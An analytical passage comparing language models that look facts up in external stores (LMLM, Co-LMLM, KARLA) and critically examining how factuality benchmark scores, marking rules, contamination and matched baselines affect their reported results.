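In both Cornell systems, the annotations determine what the network should memorize and what it should look up. For Co-LMLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 60,000 documents. Two much smaller models trained on these then annotated the rest, one marking the facts and the other writing the questions.

Gemini's instructions are to mark anything that a person might plausibly type into a search engine and to skip common knowledge. For example, it marks the year of the Battle of Gettysburg but not the statement that Paris is the capital of France. Common knowledge stays in the training text as ordinary words, so Co-LMLM is supposed to memorize it. Any claim that such a model keeps its facts outside the weights has to make an exception for common knowledge.

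To check the small annotators, Feldman and colleagues had them annotate the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles that they had not trained on. Claude Opus 5 graded the results, and the researchers reviewed several of the articles by hand. The annotators produced 790 annotations, and the articles contained 723 facts worth marking. An annotation counted as fully correct if the marked words, the question and the paraphrased answer were all right:

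| Standard | Precision (share of annotations that were correct) | Recall (share of facts correctly annotated) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| A real fact, even if the marked words are slightly off | 89.1% | 97.4% |

So the annotators find nearly everything they should, but they also mark too much. The most common error, about a third of the 189, was marking something that is not really a fact. This mainly teaches the model to make needless lookups. The sample is small, and one language model did most of the grading, but an error rate of roughly one in four is plausible for such small annotators.

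Questions that leak facts are rarer but matter more for the claim that the facts are no longer in the weights. One article states that Arun Kumar Sharma became an assistant lecturer in 1948 and, further on, that he became a reader, a more senior post, in 1962. For the first fact, the question generator wrote "What position did Arun Kumar Sharma hold before becoming a reader?" The contrastive loss falls if the network's hidden state in the earlier sentence resembles this question. The text up to that point doesn't mention the later post, so the network can reduce this loss by storing the promotion in its weights.

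Leaks made up 8.5% of the errors and occurred in 16 of the 790 annotations (2%). If the rate is the same for all of Wikipedia, from which Co-LMLM draws about 240 million entries, nearly 5 million questions leak something. The model would learn most of these facts only weakly, since each leaky question concerns a single passage. LMLM had the same problem with GPT-4o's queries. A leaked detail in those queries would be part of the text that the model trains to write, which may be why LMLM's designers filtered out the leaks.

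### Starting from a model that already has the facts

Both Cornell systems train a network from random weights and extract the store from its training text. Many organizations instead start with a finished model and a database they already trust. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) fine-tuned existing models, meaning they continued training them on a small, specialized set of texts. They used Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and two knowledge bases, the encyclopedic YAGO and the biomedical PrimeKG.

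KARLA adds one new token to the model's vocabulary for each relation in the knowledge base, 99 for YAGO and 18 for PrimeKG. To give Napoleon's date of birth, the model writes "Napoleon was born on", the token for birth dates, and the name "Napoleon" between two markers. The software then inserts the date, along with a short description if the knowledge base has one. Because each relation is a single token, the model cannot query a relation that doesn't exist, whereas LMLM can make up a relation name like "Joined Club Year". The inserted text also completes the sentence, so the model doesn't have to copy the fact and risk getting it wrong.

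The training text is synthetic. Software picks an entity and seven facts about it, favouring the relations used least so far, and GPT-5 mini writes an encyclopedia-style paragraph around these facts, with the lookups included. For YAGO, this produced 36,929 paragraphs. They cover only a small part of the knowledge base, so the model has to learn to look facts up even for entities it has not seen.

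A model has to know roughly what an entity is before it can ask a sensible question about it, so the problem of Itakura's "Position" comes up again here. Crespin and colleagues give the example of 9-hydroxyrisperidone, which most people couldn't identify from its name. To supply the missing information, they use software that replaces each entity in the prompt with its standard name and a short description from the knowledge base before the model starts. With "Japanese footballer" next to Itakura's name, the model could choose a suitable relation without having stored anything about him.

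To match a name to an entity, an encoder finds the ten entities most similar to the name, and a small language model picks the one that best fits the context. The software then fetches the fact for exactly that entity and relation. If several facts match, as with the awards Elvis Presley won, it picks one at random.

When the knowledge base has no such fact, the software inserts a failure token. Crespin and colleagues replaced 10% of the lookup results in the training text with this token, so the model learned to finish the sentence from its weights. A program can find the token in the raw output and label what follows as coming from the model's weights. Neither Cornell system offers this feature in this form. The token only marks missing facts, so a lookup that picks Napoleon III by mistake produces no token.

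KARLA's loss masks the returned text just as LMLM's does, but the mask comes too late for most facts because Qwen 3 had already trained on ordinary, unmasked text. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Crespin and colleagues write that KARLA models can be smaller because "all factual knowledge resides in the KB and not in the parameters". This describes the aim better than the result, since KARLA relies on facts in the parameters whenever a lookup fails.

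### Why lookup should need fewer parameters

There is also a theoretical argument for storing facts outside the model. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove that a model's number of parameters limits how many facts it can hold in its weights alone, and that a model that can query an external tool has no such limit.

Simple counting shows why the first result has to hold. A network with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has 2^(P·b) possible settings. A list of *N* unrelated facts, each with *n* possible values, can come out in n^N ways, and a network that recalls the whole list correctly needs a different setting for each of them. Therefore:

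N ≤ P · b / log₂ n

A birth date from the range in the first section takes 16.04 bits to store. A model the size of the largest LMLM, with 382 million parameters of 16 bits each, could hold at most 381 million such dates, or about 48 million at the more realistic rate of two bits per parameter. At either rate, storing birth dates for twice as many people would take twice as many parameters.

A lookup avoids this because the network does the same work however many people are in the database. It copies the name from the text, chooses the relation, and copies the answer it gets back. Houliston and colleagues prove the second result by constructing a small circuit that does this kind of work.

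The counting argument assumes that the facts are unrelated, but a model can work out some facts from others, and those need no extra room. The argument for lookup assumes that the store contains the fact, that the query picks out the right entry, and that the number of different kinds of question stays fixed as the store grows. KARLA, with 99 relations, comes close to meeting the last condition. LMLM is further from it, with 8.5 million relation names, although many of these are different wordings of the same relation. The year in Itakura's biography shows how easily a query can fail to pick out the right entry.

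A construction also proves only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them. Houliston and colleagues rely on experiments to test whether it does. In controlled tests, tool-using models consistently recalled more facts than models that memorized them. Teaching pretrained models to use a tool also worked better than fine-tuning them on the facts.

I think the theory is a good reason to expect small models to benefit. It matters less for large models, which can store an encyclopedia's worth of facts.

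Facts moved out of the network still take up space. Co-LMLM's largest store has 2.2 billion entries, each with a search key compressed to 96 bytes. The keys take up about 211 gigabytes, not counting the text, while the network takes up less than one gigabyte.

### What each choice costs

| | LMLM | Co-LMLM | KARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Random weights | A finished model |
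| Largest network | 382 million parameters | 360 million | 8 billion |
| Origin of the store | The training text | The training text | An existing knowledge base |
| Form of an entry | Entity, relation, value | A span of text | Entity, relation, value |
| Query | Words | A hidden state | A relation token and a name |
| If nothing matches | "Unknown", or ordinary generation | Ordinary generation | A failure token, then ordinary generation |

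Training from scratch is the only one of these approaches that can keep a fact from entering the weights. It is also the most expensive, because a developer has to annotate the whole training text and then repeat pre-training. This is affordable for small models, and each LMLM took at most eight days on a single H100, a graphics processor for AI work. It would cost much more for a leading commercial model, which is far larger than any of the published systems. Fine-tuning works with much larger networks than these and needs far less text, but it leaves the old facts in place.

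Fixed relations keep queries simple and easy to check, but KARLA cannot look up a fact that fits none of its 99 relations for YAGO. Free text covers more facts. From the same Wikipedia text, Co-LMLM extracted about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million for a version of LMLM that Feldman and colleagues rebuilt. But Co-LMLM's entries are harder to interpret on their own. The relation in a triple shows what the value means, whereas a Co-LMLM entry may be just the word "monthly", and a reader has to follow the link to the source to find out what was monthly.

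Feldman and colleagues trained a variant of Co-LMLM that writes out a question of about 13 tokens before each lookup. A person can read these questions, but forming each one took 28.6 milliseconds, compared with 2.2 milliseconds when the hidden state is used as the query, not counting the search itself. The variant also scored lower on every factual test.

Hidden queries also have a less obvious drawback. The search keys are hidden states of one particular network, so training that network further can make them out of date. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem. It matters because developers nearly always fine-tune a model after pre-training, for example to make it follow instructions. LMLM's keys come from a separate encoder that reads ordinary words, so its database still works after the language model changes, and another model could use it too.

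## Choosing question-answering tests and reading their scores

To show that an external store helps, researchers usually report a score on a question-answering test. Feldman and colleagues tested Co-LMLM on five such tests, and Crespin and colleagues tested KARLA on two of the same five. Each test has its own source of correct answers and its own marking rules, which can change a score as much as switching models does.

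### The five tests

| Test | Task | Source of the correct answers | Marking by Feldman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer 17,944 trivia questions | The trivia fans who wrote them, plus alternative names from Wikipedia | Correct if any accepted name appears in the first 100 characters |
| PopQA | Answer 1,399 questions about obscure subjects | Wikidata | Same as TriviaQA |
| T-REx | Complete 11,615 statements with the right name | Wikidata entries matched to Wikipedia sentences | Correct if the answer appears in the first five tokens |
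| SimpleQA Verified | Answer 1,000 short, difficult questions | Web pages that the question writers found, with corrections from Google researchers | A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted |
| FActScore | Write short biographies of 183 people | Wikipedia | A language model splits each biography into single claims and checks them; the score is factual precision |

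Mallen and colleagues made PopQA in 2023 by inserting entries from Wikidata, a database run by the organization behind Wikipedia, into question templates. An entry linking the novel *Smoke* to Lisa Unger becomes "Who is the author of Smoke?" The 1,399 questions are those about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month (Crespin and colleagues say a week). Elsahar and colleagues made T-REx in 2018 by searching Wikipedia for sentences that express a Wikidata entry. A test item is a statement of this kind with the final name removed.

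SimpleQA Verified is the hardest of the five. OpenAI introduced the original SimpleQA, with 4,326 questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), because leading models were doing so well on TriviaQA that it no longer separated them. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates from the original, which had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They also dropped questions whose sources restrict AI companies' crawlers, balanced the topics and checked the official answers against other sources. One remaining question is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride basketball team in the 2017–18 season (the answer is 25).

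When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This keeps the test difficult, but only for models that answer from memory. Few web pages give Radović's number of games, so few models learn it, but a system that can open the right page can easily answer the question. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools such as web search answer nearly every question correctly, and they recommend using the test only to measure parametric knowledge.

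### How marking rules change a score

Text matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but the results can be strange. A model that answers "Lisa Unger or Stephen King" gets full credit for *Smoke* because one of the names is right. If "US" is an accepted name and the software compares letters instead of whole words, "Russia" also counts as correct because it contains "us". A correct name that starts after the hundredth character gets no credit. Feldman and colleagues also delete the retrieved text before marking, so Co-LMLM gets credit only when it restates the fact in the text it generates itself.

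PopQA scores from separate papers are clearly unsafe to compare, as two results for LMLM show. Crespin and colleagues report that a 382-million-parameter LMLM scored 52.0%. Feldman and colleagues report 26.6% for their rebuilt version, which has 360 million parameters and about twice as much training text, and which they consider stronger. Crespin and colleagues turned each question into a sentence for the model to complete, accepted the answer anywhere in the output, and clarified ambiguous names. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models.

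FActScore has a different weakness. It doesn't measure what a biography leaves out. Crespin and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model in two ways. With the subject's knowledge-base entries pasted into its prompt, the model made about 30 claims per biography, and Wikipedia supported 55.5% of them. With KARLA, it made about 43 claims, and Wikipedia supported 53.7%. KARLA therefore scored lower even though it produced more supported claims per biography, roughly 23 against 17. It also produced more unsupported claims, about 20 against 13. Which method is better depends on what the biography is for, and can't be judged from the percentage alone.

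SimpleQA Verified has an official score that combines two shares:

F = 2C / (1 + A)

Here *C* is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and *A* is the share that it attempted. *F* is the harmonic mean of *C* and *C*/*A*, the share of attempts that were correct. A model that attempts every question gets *F* = *C*. A model that gets the same number right but declines some questions gets a higher *F*.

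In the results of Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% correctly, for a score of 0.384 / 1.355, or 28.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 96.9% and answered 27.8% correctly, for a score of 28.2%. The two models have nearly the same score on the leaderboard, but Opus was right in 54% of its attempts and Flash in 29%, a difference that matters a great deal for judging fabrication.

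### A small model and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Feldman and colleagues report that a Co-LMLM with 360 million parameters answered 21.7% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, plus or minus 2.6 points. Citing the public leaderboard, they describe this score as in line with GPT-4o-mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The comparison suggests that a network small enough for a phone answers factual questions better than one of these two commercial models.

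The main problem is that Co-LMLM took the test open-book, with its index of about 240 million Wikipedia entries, while Claude and the other models on the leaderboard took it closed-book. Other open-book systems get nearly every question right, so Co-LMLM's score of 21.7% is low by comparison.

Claude often declines to answer, which also affects the comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the questions when given no further instructions, so it could answer at most 36% correctly. Co-LMLM has not been trained to decline, and Feldman and colleagues report the share of all questions answered correctly, a measure that doesn't penalize wrong guesses.

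Even the ranking is doubtful. A comparison table from Google DeepMind gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 29.3% on this test, which is above Co-LMLM's. What that number means depends on which measure it is:

- If 29.3% is the share of questions answered correctly, Claude leads by 7.6 points. With 1,000 questions, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.
- If 29.3% is the combined score F, and Claude attempted 36% of the questions as in Epoch AI's run, then it answered 0.293 × 1.36 / 2 = 19.9% correctly. Co-LMLM would be ahead by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error, while Claude would have been right in 55% of its attempts.

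Google DeepMind (2025) calls the matching figures for its Gemini models "accuracy", which favours the first reading. But Gemini models attempt almost every question, so their scores on the two measures are nearly the same and can't show which reading is correct. The claim is true on the second reading, but only because Claude declined most of the questions.

The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is also puzzling. The Decoder, a news site, reported that this model scored 8.6% on the original SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues tested a different OpenAI model, o4-mini, on the verified version, and it scored 23.0%, much closer to Co-LMLM's score. The claim could come from confusing the two names or from an unusual leaderboard entry.

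Co-LMLM's 21.7% is still not a bad result for such a small network. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, answered 1.3% of the questions correctly, or 15.3% with a simple form of RAG. Co-LMLM can evidently find and use entries on very obscure subjects about a fifth of the time. This is evidence about its lookup mechanism, but it is not evidence that the network knows more than Claude or would give users more reliable answers.

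### When the store and the answers share a source

Suppose Wikipedia gives the wrong birth year for a minor painter. A store built from Wikipedia holds the same wrong year, and a model that looks up the year there will repeat it. FActScore counts the claim as supported because it matches Wikipedia. A model that gave the true year, learned from a museum catalogue in its training data, would lose credit.

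Most of the published results have this problem to some degree. Co-LMLM's store comes from Wikipedia, and so do the pages FActScore uses for checking and the sentences behind T-REx. KARLA was tested on PopQA with YAGO as its store. PopQA comes from Wikidata, which is also YAGO's main source, so the questions, the correct answers and the store all go back to the same database.

SimpleQA Verified is less tied to a single source, but Haas and colleagues found that encyclopedias were prominent among its reference links. They also dropped questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers, which removed 30% of the questions left at that stage and probably increased the encyclopedias' share of the links. TriviaQA is the most independent of the five. Its question writers had no knowledge base in mind, although Wikipedia supplies many of the accepted names.

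High scores on the other tests therefore show mainly that a system can find the right entry and repeat it, whether or not the entry is true. To test how quickly KARLA adopts new facts, Crespin and colleagues replaced all the facts about 400 subjects with facts about other subjects, so that Paris might get London's population. KARLA's answers agreed with the altered store 96.1% of the time.

Wrong birth years are fairly rare in Wikipedia, so for ordinary facts about well-documented subjects, agreement with it is decent evidence of truth. Coverage is a more serious concern, because a store drawn from the same source as the questions nearly always contains the answer, and a hospital or a law firm can't count on that with its own questions. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their factual tests mainly cover Wikipedia-style knowledge. In their tests, Co-LMLM predicted general web text poorly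 with the Wikipedia store and much better with a store that also included web pages. They take this as a sign of how much Wikipedia leaves out.

Crespin and colleagues also made PopQA easier. Many of its questions use names that several people or works share, and they replaced these with exact Wikipedia titles to measure recall of facts separately from working out who or what a question is about. That separation is reasonable, but real users often type ambiguous names. When Crespin and colleagues swapped their method of matching names to entities for a simpler one, accuracy changed by only about one point. They attribute this to the exact titles and expect name matching to matter much more in actual use.

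Feldman and colleagues left the names as they were, so a good answer can be marked wrong. When asked "Who is the author of Rage?", Co-LMLM answered Bob Woodward, who did write a book called *Rage*, but so did at least four other authors, and the official answer is Jonathan Kellerman.

### Questions that have leaked

A model can also answer correctly because it saw the question during training. In 2020, Patrick Lewis, Pontus Stenetorp and Sebastian Riedel compared the training and test questions of three popular datasets, including TriviaQA. About 30% of the test questions had a near-duplicate among the training questions, and models at the time did far worse on questions they could not have memorized.

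Those models had trained on an official set of practice questions. Current models train on large parts of the web, where people discuss and republish the tests themselves. Epoch AI suspects that the training data for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct included material from SimpleQA Verified.

Systems that search the web can find a test's answers online during the test. In 2025, Han, Mankikar and colleagues examined the search records of AI agents on three tests, including SimpleQA. For about 3% of the questions, an agent had found a copy of the test, with the answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. This barely changes an overall score because so few questions are affected, but the number of copies online tends to grow as a test becomes popular.

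Anyone with access to a fixed store can check it for leaks by searching for the test questions. A store made from Wikipedia articles is unlikely to contain them, except for those in T-REx, whose statements come from Wikipedia. An ordinary 360-million-parameter model trained only on Wikipedia scored 46.3% on T-REx, and the matching Co-LMLM scored 47.4% with its store. On SimpleQA Verified, the same two models scored 0.3% and 21.2%.

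Feldman and colleagues also gave three different models four Wikipedia passages with each T-REx statement. All three then scored between 86% and 87%, regardless of their earlier scores. The search for passages had probably often found the original sentence, which included the name missing from the statement. T-REx is therefore a weak test of whether a store adds knowledge.

### Wrong marks and margins of error

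Using a language model as the grader avoids the crude mistakes of text matching, but its judgments are less consistent. To find the inconsistencies, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark the same responses ten times, at a setting that made its output more variable, then read the responses whose marks varied most. The grader had trouble with vague refusals, correct answers that included extra information, and numbers that were nearly right. For example, when asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, one model answered 2,111,532. The official answer was 2,111,578, so the response was wrong under the original rules.

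They fixed the last problem by stating an acceptable range for each number. On the same 1,073 questions, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score from 56.5% to 58.4% without any change to the model. Differences of a point or two between papers can therefore come from the marking instructions alone. Differences in FActScore may also come from how the claims were checked, since Feldman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Crespin and colleagues used ChatGPT.

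The official answers also contain mistakes. When Haas and colleagues compared sources for 1,218 of the questions, they removed 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The rate in the original set may have been lower, because they had already been selecting questions that three strong models answered wrongly, and a question with a wrong official answer is very likely to pass that filter. Any test that keeps the questions models fail will collect faulty questions this way unless someone checks them afterwards.

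A margin of error covers none of these problems. It describes only how much a score would vary if the test had used a different sample of similar questions. For a share *p* of *n* questions, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With *p* at 0.217 and *n* at 1,000, this comes to 0.026, the 2.6 points that Feldman and colleagues report. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

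The margin is still useful for judging small differences. Feldman and colleagues write that adding web text to Co-LMLM's training further improved its short answers. On TriviaQA, the score rose from 31.4% to 36.9%, with margins of about one point, so that improvement is real. On SimpleQA Verified, it rose from 21.2% to 21.7%, with margins of about 2.5 points, so the change is too small to be evidence of improvement.

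### Where current models stand

Large models have become much better at recalling obscure facts without an external store. Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached about 77% in early 2026.

Newer results from Epoch AI are not comparable with its older ones. Since August 2026, it has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. The models it retested had declined to answer 15% of questions on average before the change and declined under 1% after it, and Epoch AI withdrew the earlier scores. The change makes the test a cleaner measure of what models can recall, but the new scores can't show whether a model would normally admit that it doesn't know.

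The FACTS Benchmark Suite, also from Google, has four parts, which cover answering from a supplied document, answering from memory, using web search and interpreting images. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the memory questions reflect what many users want to know, and every answer must have support in Wikipedia, so a system with a Wikipedia store would have every answer available. Gemini 3 Pro led at the December launch with 68.8% overall and 76.4%, plus or minus 1.8, on the memory part. By March 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 67.7% overall and 78.9% on memory. Its overall score is lower than the leading score in December, so the scoring or the questions had probably changed.

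Google keeps part of the FACTS question set private, which helps prevent leaks. But it also runs the leaderboard, where its own models rank first. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* cautions journalists about who is doing the measuring.

*AA-Omniscience*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower the score, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. When the test appeared, the best model scored 4.8. GPT-6 Astra now leads with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct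 answers, 67%. Its two scores imply that it answers about 24% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered.

AA-Omniscience is useful for judging an external store because its questions don't come mainly from Wikipedia. Neither Feldman and colleagues nor Crespin and colleagues used it. A Wikipedia store would probably do worse there than on PopQA, and the size of the drop would show how well the method works when nobody has matched the store to the questions.

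The best closed-book models correctly answer about three-quarters of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, several times as many as Co-LMLM does with its index. The externalized systems built so far don't come close to the accuracy of the largest models, so the current case for moving facts out of the weights is that it allows smaller models, easier correction and traceable answers.

### Questions to ask of any score

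The table applies eight questions to one of KARLA's most impressive results. With KARLA, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 78.6% on PopQA, compared with 27.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model without it.

| Question | Answer for KARLA on PopQA |
|---|---|
| Did both sides have a store? | No, the larger model answered from memory. |
| Do the store and the correct answers share a source? | Yes, Wikidata. |
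| What counts as correct? | The official answer has to appear somewhere in the output. |
| What does a model lose by declining? | The same as for a wrong answer. |
| Did the researchers change the questions? | Yes, they made ambiguous names exact and turned questions into sentences to complete. |
| Could the system have seen the answers in training? | KARLA's own training text covers at most 36,929 of YAGO's 49 million entities, so it can't explain much. Qwen 3's earlier training may have included some answers, but this applies to both models. |
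| Is the difference larger than the margin of error? | Yes, by far: 51 points, with margins of a little over 2 points each. |
| Who ran the test? | KARLA's designers. |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and the small model can find the right entry when the knowledge base contains it and the name is exact. The first answer in the table limits the result most, because it leaves open how the larger model would have done with the same knowledge base.

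## Setting up a fair comparison with ordinary models

Crespin and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with the same knowledge base by pasting all the entries about each question's subject into the prompt. Its PopQA score rose from 27.3% to 58.7%, which cut the lead of the 0.6-billion-parameter KARLA model from 51 points to 20. Most of the original gap therefore came from having access to the knowledge base.

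Even the remaining 20 points are hard to interpret, because Crespin and colleagues trained the small model to use the knowledge base and gave the large one no such training. To credit a gain to externalization, a comparison has to hold five things equal:

1. Training text. Both models should learn from the same documents, with the same number of passes.
2. Size. The count should include every network that the system runs. The 0.6-billion-parameter KARLA model relies on a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model to match names to entities.
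3. Computation. The total should cover annotating the text and building the store as well as training.
4. Information. If the store contains facts that the ordinary model never saw, the comparison partly measures the value of those facts.
5. Retrieval. The ordinary model should also have a store to consult, or the test compares an open-book exam with a closed-book one.

The cleanest control would be a model trained on the same annotated text, with the same lookups but without the mask, so that it also memorizes the facts. If it scored as well, the gain would come from the lookups, not from keeping facts out of the weights. The main results for LMLM, Co-LMLM and KARLA don't include such a model.

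### LMLM and its matched model

For each LMLM, Zhao and colleagues trained a standard model with the same architecture and settings on the same 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, but without lookups. The table shows two of their four pairs and a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, that they used to test RAG. All scores are percentages.

| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
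| LMLM, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Standard, 355 million | 14.4 | 44.9 | 21.4 |
| LMLM, 355 million | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 355 million | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 with RAG | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |

At 382 million parameters, LMLM's factual precision was 31.9%, more than double the standard model's 14.0%. Zhao and colleagues counted 33.7 claims per biography for LMLM and 32.4 for the standard model, so the gain didn't come from writing less. About 11 of LMLM's claims per biography were supported, compared with about 5 of the standard model's. Feldman and colleagues also found a gain when they rebuilt LMLM with a different architecture and more training text. The rebuilt LMLM scored 22.9%, compared with 10.0% for their matched model.

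The comparison is good evidence that a small network does better by looking facts up than by memorizing them from the same text. The database came from the training text, so LMLM had no extra facts. But the standard model had no retrieval in any of the tests, and any form of it might have helped that model too.

The gain on T-REx was smaller, even though the software forced a lookup at the blank in each statement. The gain also depends on how answers are scored. On the preprint's stricter score, which requires the first generated word to be right, the two 382-million-parameter models are almost level, at 34.6% and 34.5%.

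A more serious problem is that the comparison with RAG changes the training text along with the method. The preprint labels the RAG baseline "standard", the same name it uses for the matched models, but the baseline's scores without retrieval, 15.2% on FActScore and 28.4% on T-REx, are those of GPT-2 as OpenAI released it. The matched model of that size scored 14.4% and 44.9%. Zhao and colleagues corrected the label in the version published at the ICLR conference, where they identified the baseline as OpenAI's model. The matched model was therefore never tested with retrieval.

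The RAG set-up was also basic. A keyword search picked four Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, and the software placed them before the prompt with an instruction to answer from the documents. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, and Zhao and colleagues expect RAG to do better with larger models that were.

Even so, RAG won by 17 points on T-REx, where a search can turn up the original sentence. LMLM won by 14.5 points on PopQA and by 3.8 on FActScore. The FActScore lead could be partly luck, because it rests on only 100 biographies. Feldman and colleagues report a margin of error of about 2 points for similar scores on 183 biographies, which corresponds to about 2.7 points on each score with 100.

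### Co-LMLM with and without RAG

Feldman and colleagues ran the comparison that was missing for LMLM. They trained an ordinary 360-million-parameter model on the same 90 billion tokens of web text as Co-LMLM, followed by the same mix of web text and Wikipedia, and then tested both models with and without RAG:

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
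| Matched model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM beats the matched model on all four tests when the matched model has no RAG. Adding RAG puts the matched model ahead on TriviaQA and T-REx, but Co-LMLM still leads on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified. These differences are all too large to be due to chance. On SimpleQA Verified, adding RAG to the matched model cuts Co-LMLM's lead from 20.4 points to 6.4.

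When both models use RAG, Co-LMLM leads the matched model by 6.3 points on TriviaQA, 17.9 on PopQA, 12.5 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.1 on T-REx. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other, which seems right for TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified. On PopQA, however, adding RAG to Co-LMLM gained only 1.2 points, less than the margin of error. The comparison also isn't quite even, since Co-LMLM with RAG has two stores and the matched model has one.

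The two stores also differ in ways unrelated to externalization. RAG searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia by keyword, while Co-LMLM searched a more recent copy with a method learned in training. The 2018 copy has no information about later events, and a better search method might have raised the RAG scores.

RAG has an advantage in this comparison because it retrieves passages for every question, whereas Co-LMLM has to decide when to look something up. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before each answer, Co-LMLM's TriviaQA score rose from 36.9% to 43.3%, about level with the matched model's 42.5% with RAG. Its loss on TriviaQA therefore seems to come mostly from missed lookups. Forcing lookups also raised its SimpleQA Verified score to 27.6%, but raised its T-REx score only to 59.3%, far below RAG's 86.4%.

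The variant of Co-LMLM that writes out its questions in words is further evidence that lookup quality matters a great deal. Keeping facts out of the weights can make a model worse if it then fails to find them in the store. This variant trained on the same annotated text, so it was meant to keep the same facts out of its weights, but it scored 15.4% on TriviaQA and 38.5% on T-REx, below the ordinary matched model without any retrieval. It beat that model on PopQA, with 43.2%, and on biographies, with 25.0% against 11.9%.

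Feldman and colleagues also gave RAG to SmolLM2, a publicly released model that has the same architecture but was trained on more than 40 times as much text (4 trillion tokens). It scored 52.2% on TriviaQA, higher than any model in the table, but only 36.9% on PopQA. More training text plus ordinary RAG worked best for popular trivia, but Co-LMLM was still well ahead on obscure subjects.

### What the short description does for KARLA

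To find out how much KARLA depends on the short descriptions in its prompts, Crespin and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. The table shows the results for their smallest and largest models:

| Version of Qwen 3 | FActScore, 0.6 billion | PopQA, 0.6 billion | FActScore, 8 billion | PopQA, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no store | 22.8 | 16.4 | 26.4 | 27.3 |
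| KARLA, every lookup fails | 23.2 | 17.7 | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| KARLA without the description | 24.5 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 66.4 |
| KARLA | 53.0 | 78.6 | 57.3 | 80.6 |
| Untuned, entries pasted into the prompt | 53.1 | 54.5 | 58.2 | 58.7 |

For the small model, the description and the lookups together raised factual precision by 30 points, from 22.8% in the untuned model to 53.0%, but each on its own added less than 2 points. Without the description, precision was 24.5%. When every lookup failed, it was 23.2%. The description should still have been in the prompt in that case, because by Crespin and colleagues' definition this version differs from KARLA only in the failed lookups.

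This is probably because a small network can't choose useful lookups from a name like "Ko Itakura" alone. PopQA questions avoid this problem by stating the relation, as in "Who is the author of Smoke?". On PopQA, the lookups raised the small model's score from 16.4% to 56.0% even without the description.

The gain on biographies can't be credited to lookups alone, because adding a description from the knowledge base to the prompt is a limited form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The larger model did better without the description, scoring 38.7% on biographies, perhaps because it recognizes more names. Crespin and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and describe retrieval and parametric knowledge as "entangled rather than substitutable".

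They also write that KARLA outperforms the version with pasted entries on both tests. Their figures support this for PopQA, where KARLA leads by 22 to 25 points across the four model sizes. On biographies, the version with pasted entries scored slightly higher at three of the four sizes, and KARLA led only at 4 billion parameters, by 58.9% to 56.8%. The test used 100 biographies, so the result is best treated as a tie, although KARLA's biographies contain more claims.

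Part of KARLA's lead on PopQA may also come from the description, since the prompts with pasted entries don't include one. Without the description, the lead falls to between 1.5 and 11 points. The model with pasted entries also wasn't fine-tuned, and training it to pick the right entry from a list might well have eliminated the rest of the lead.

Crespin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 on the same paragraphs without lookups, which gives a properly matched model. They report its perplexity (8.79 at the smallest size, compared with 7.09 for KARLA) but not its scores on PopQA or FActScore.

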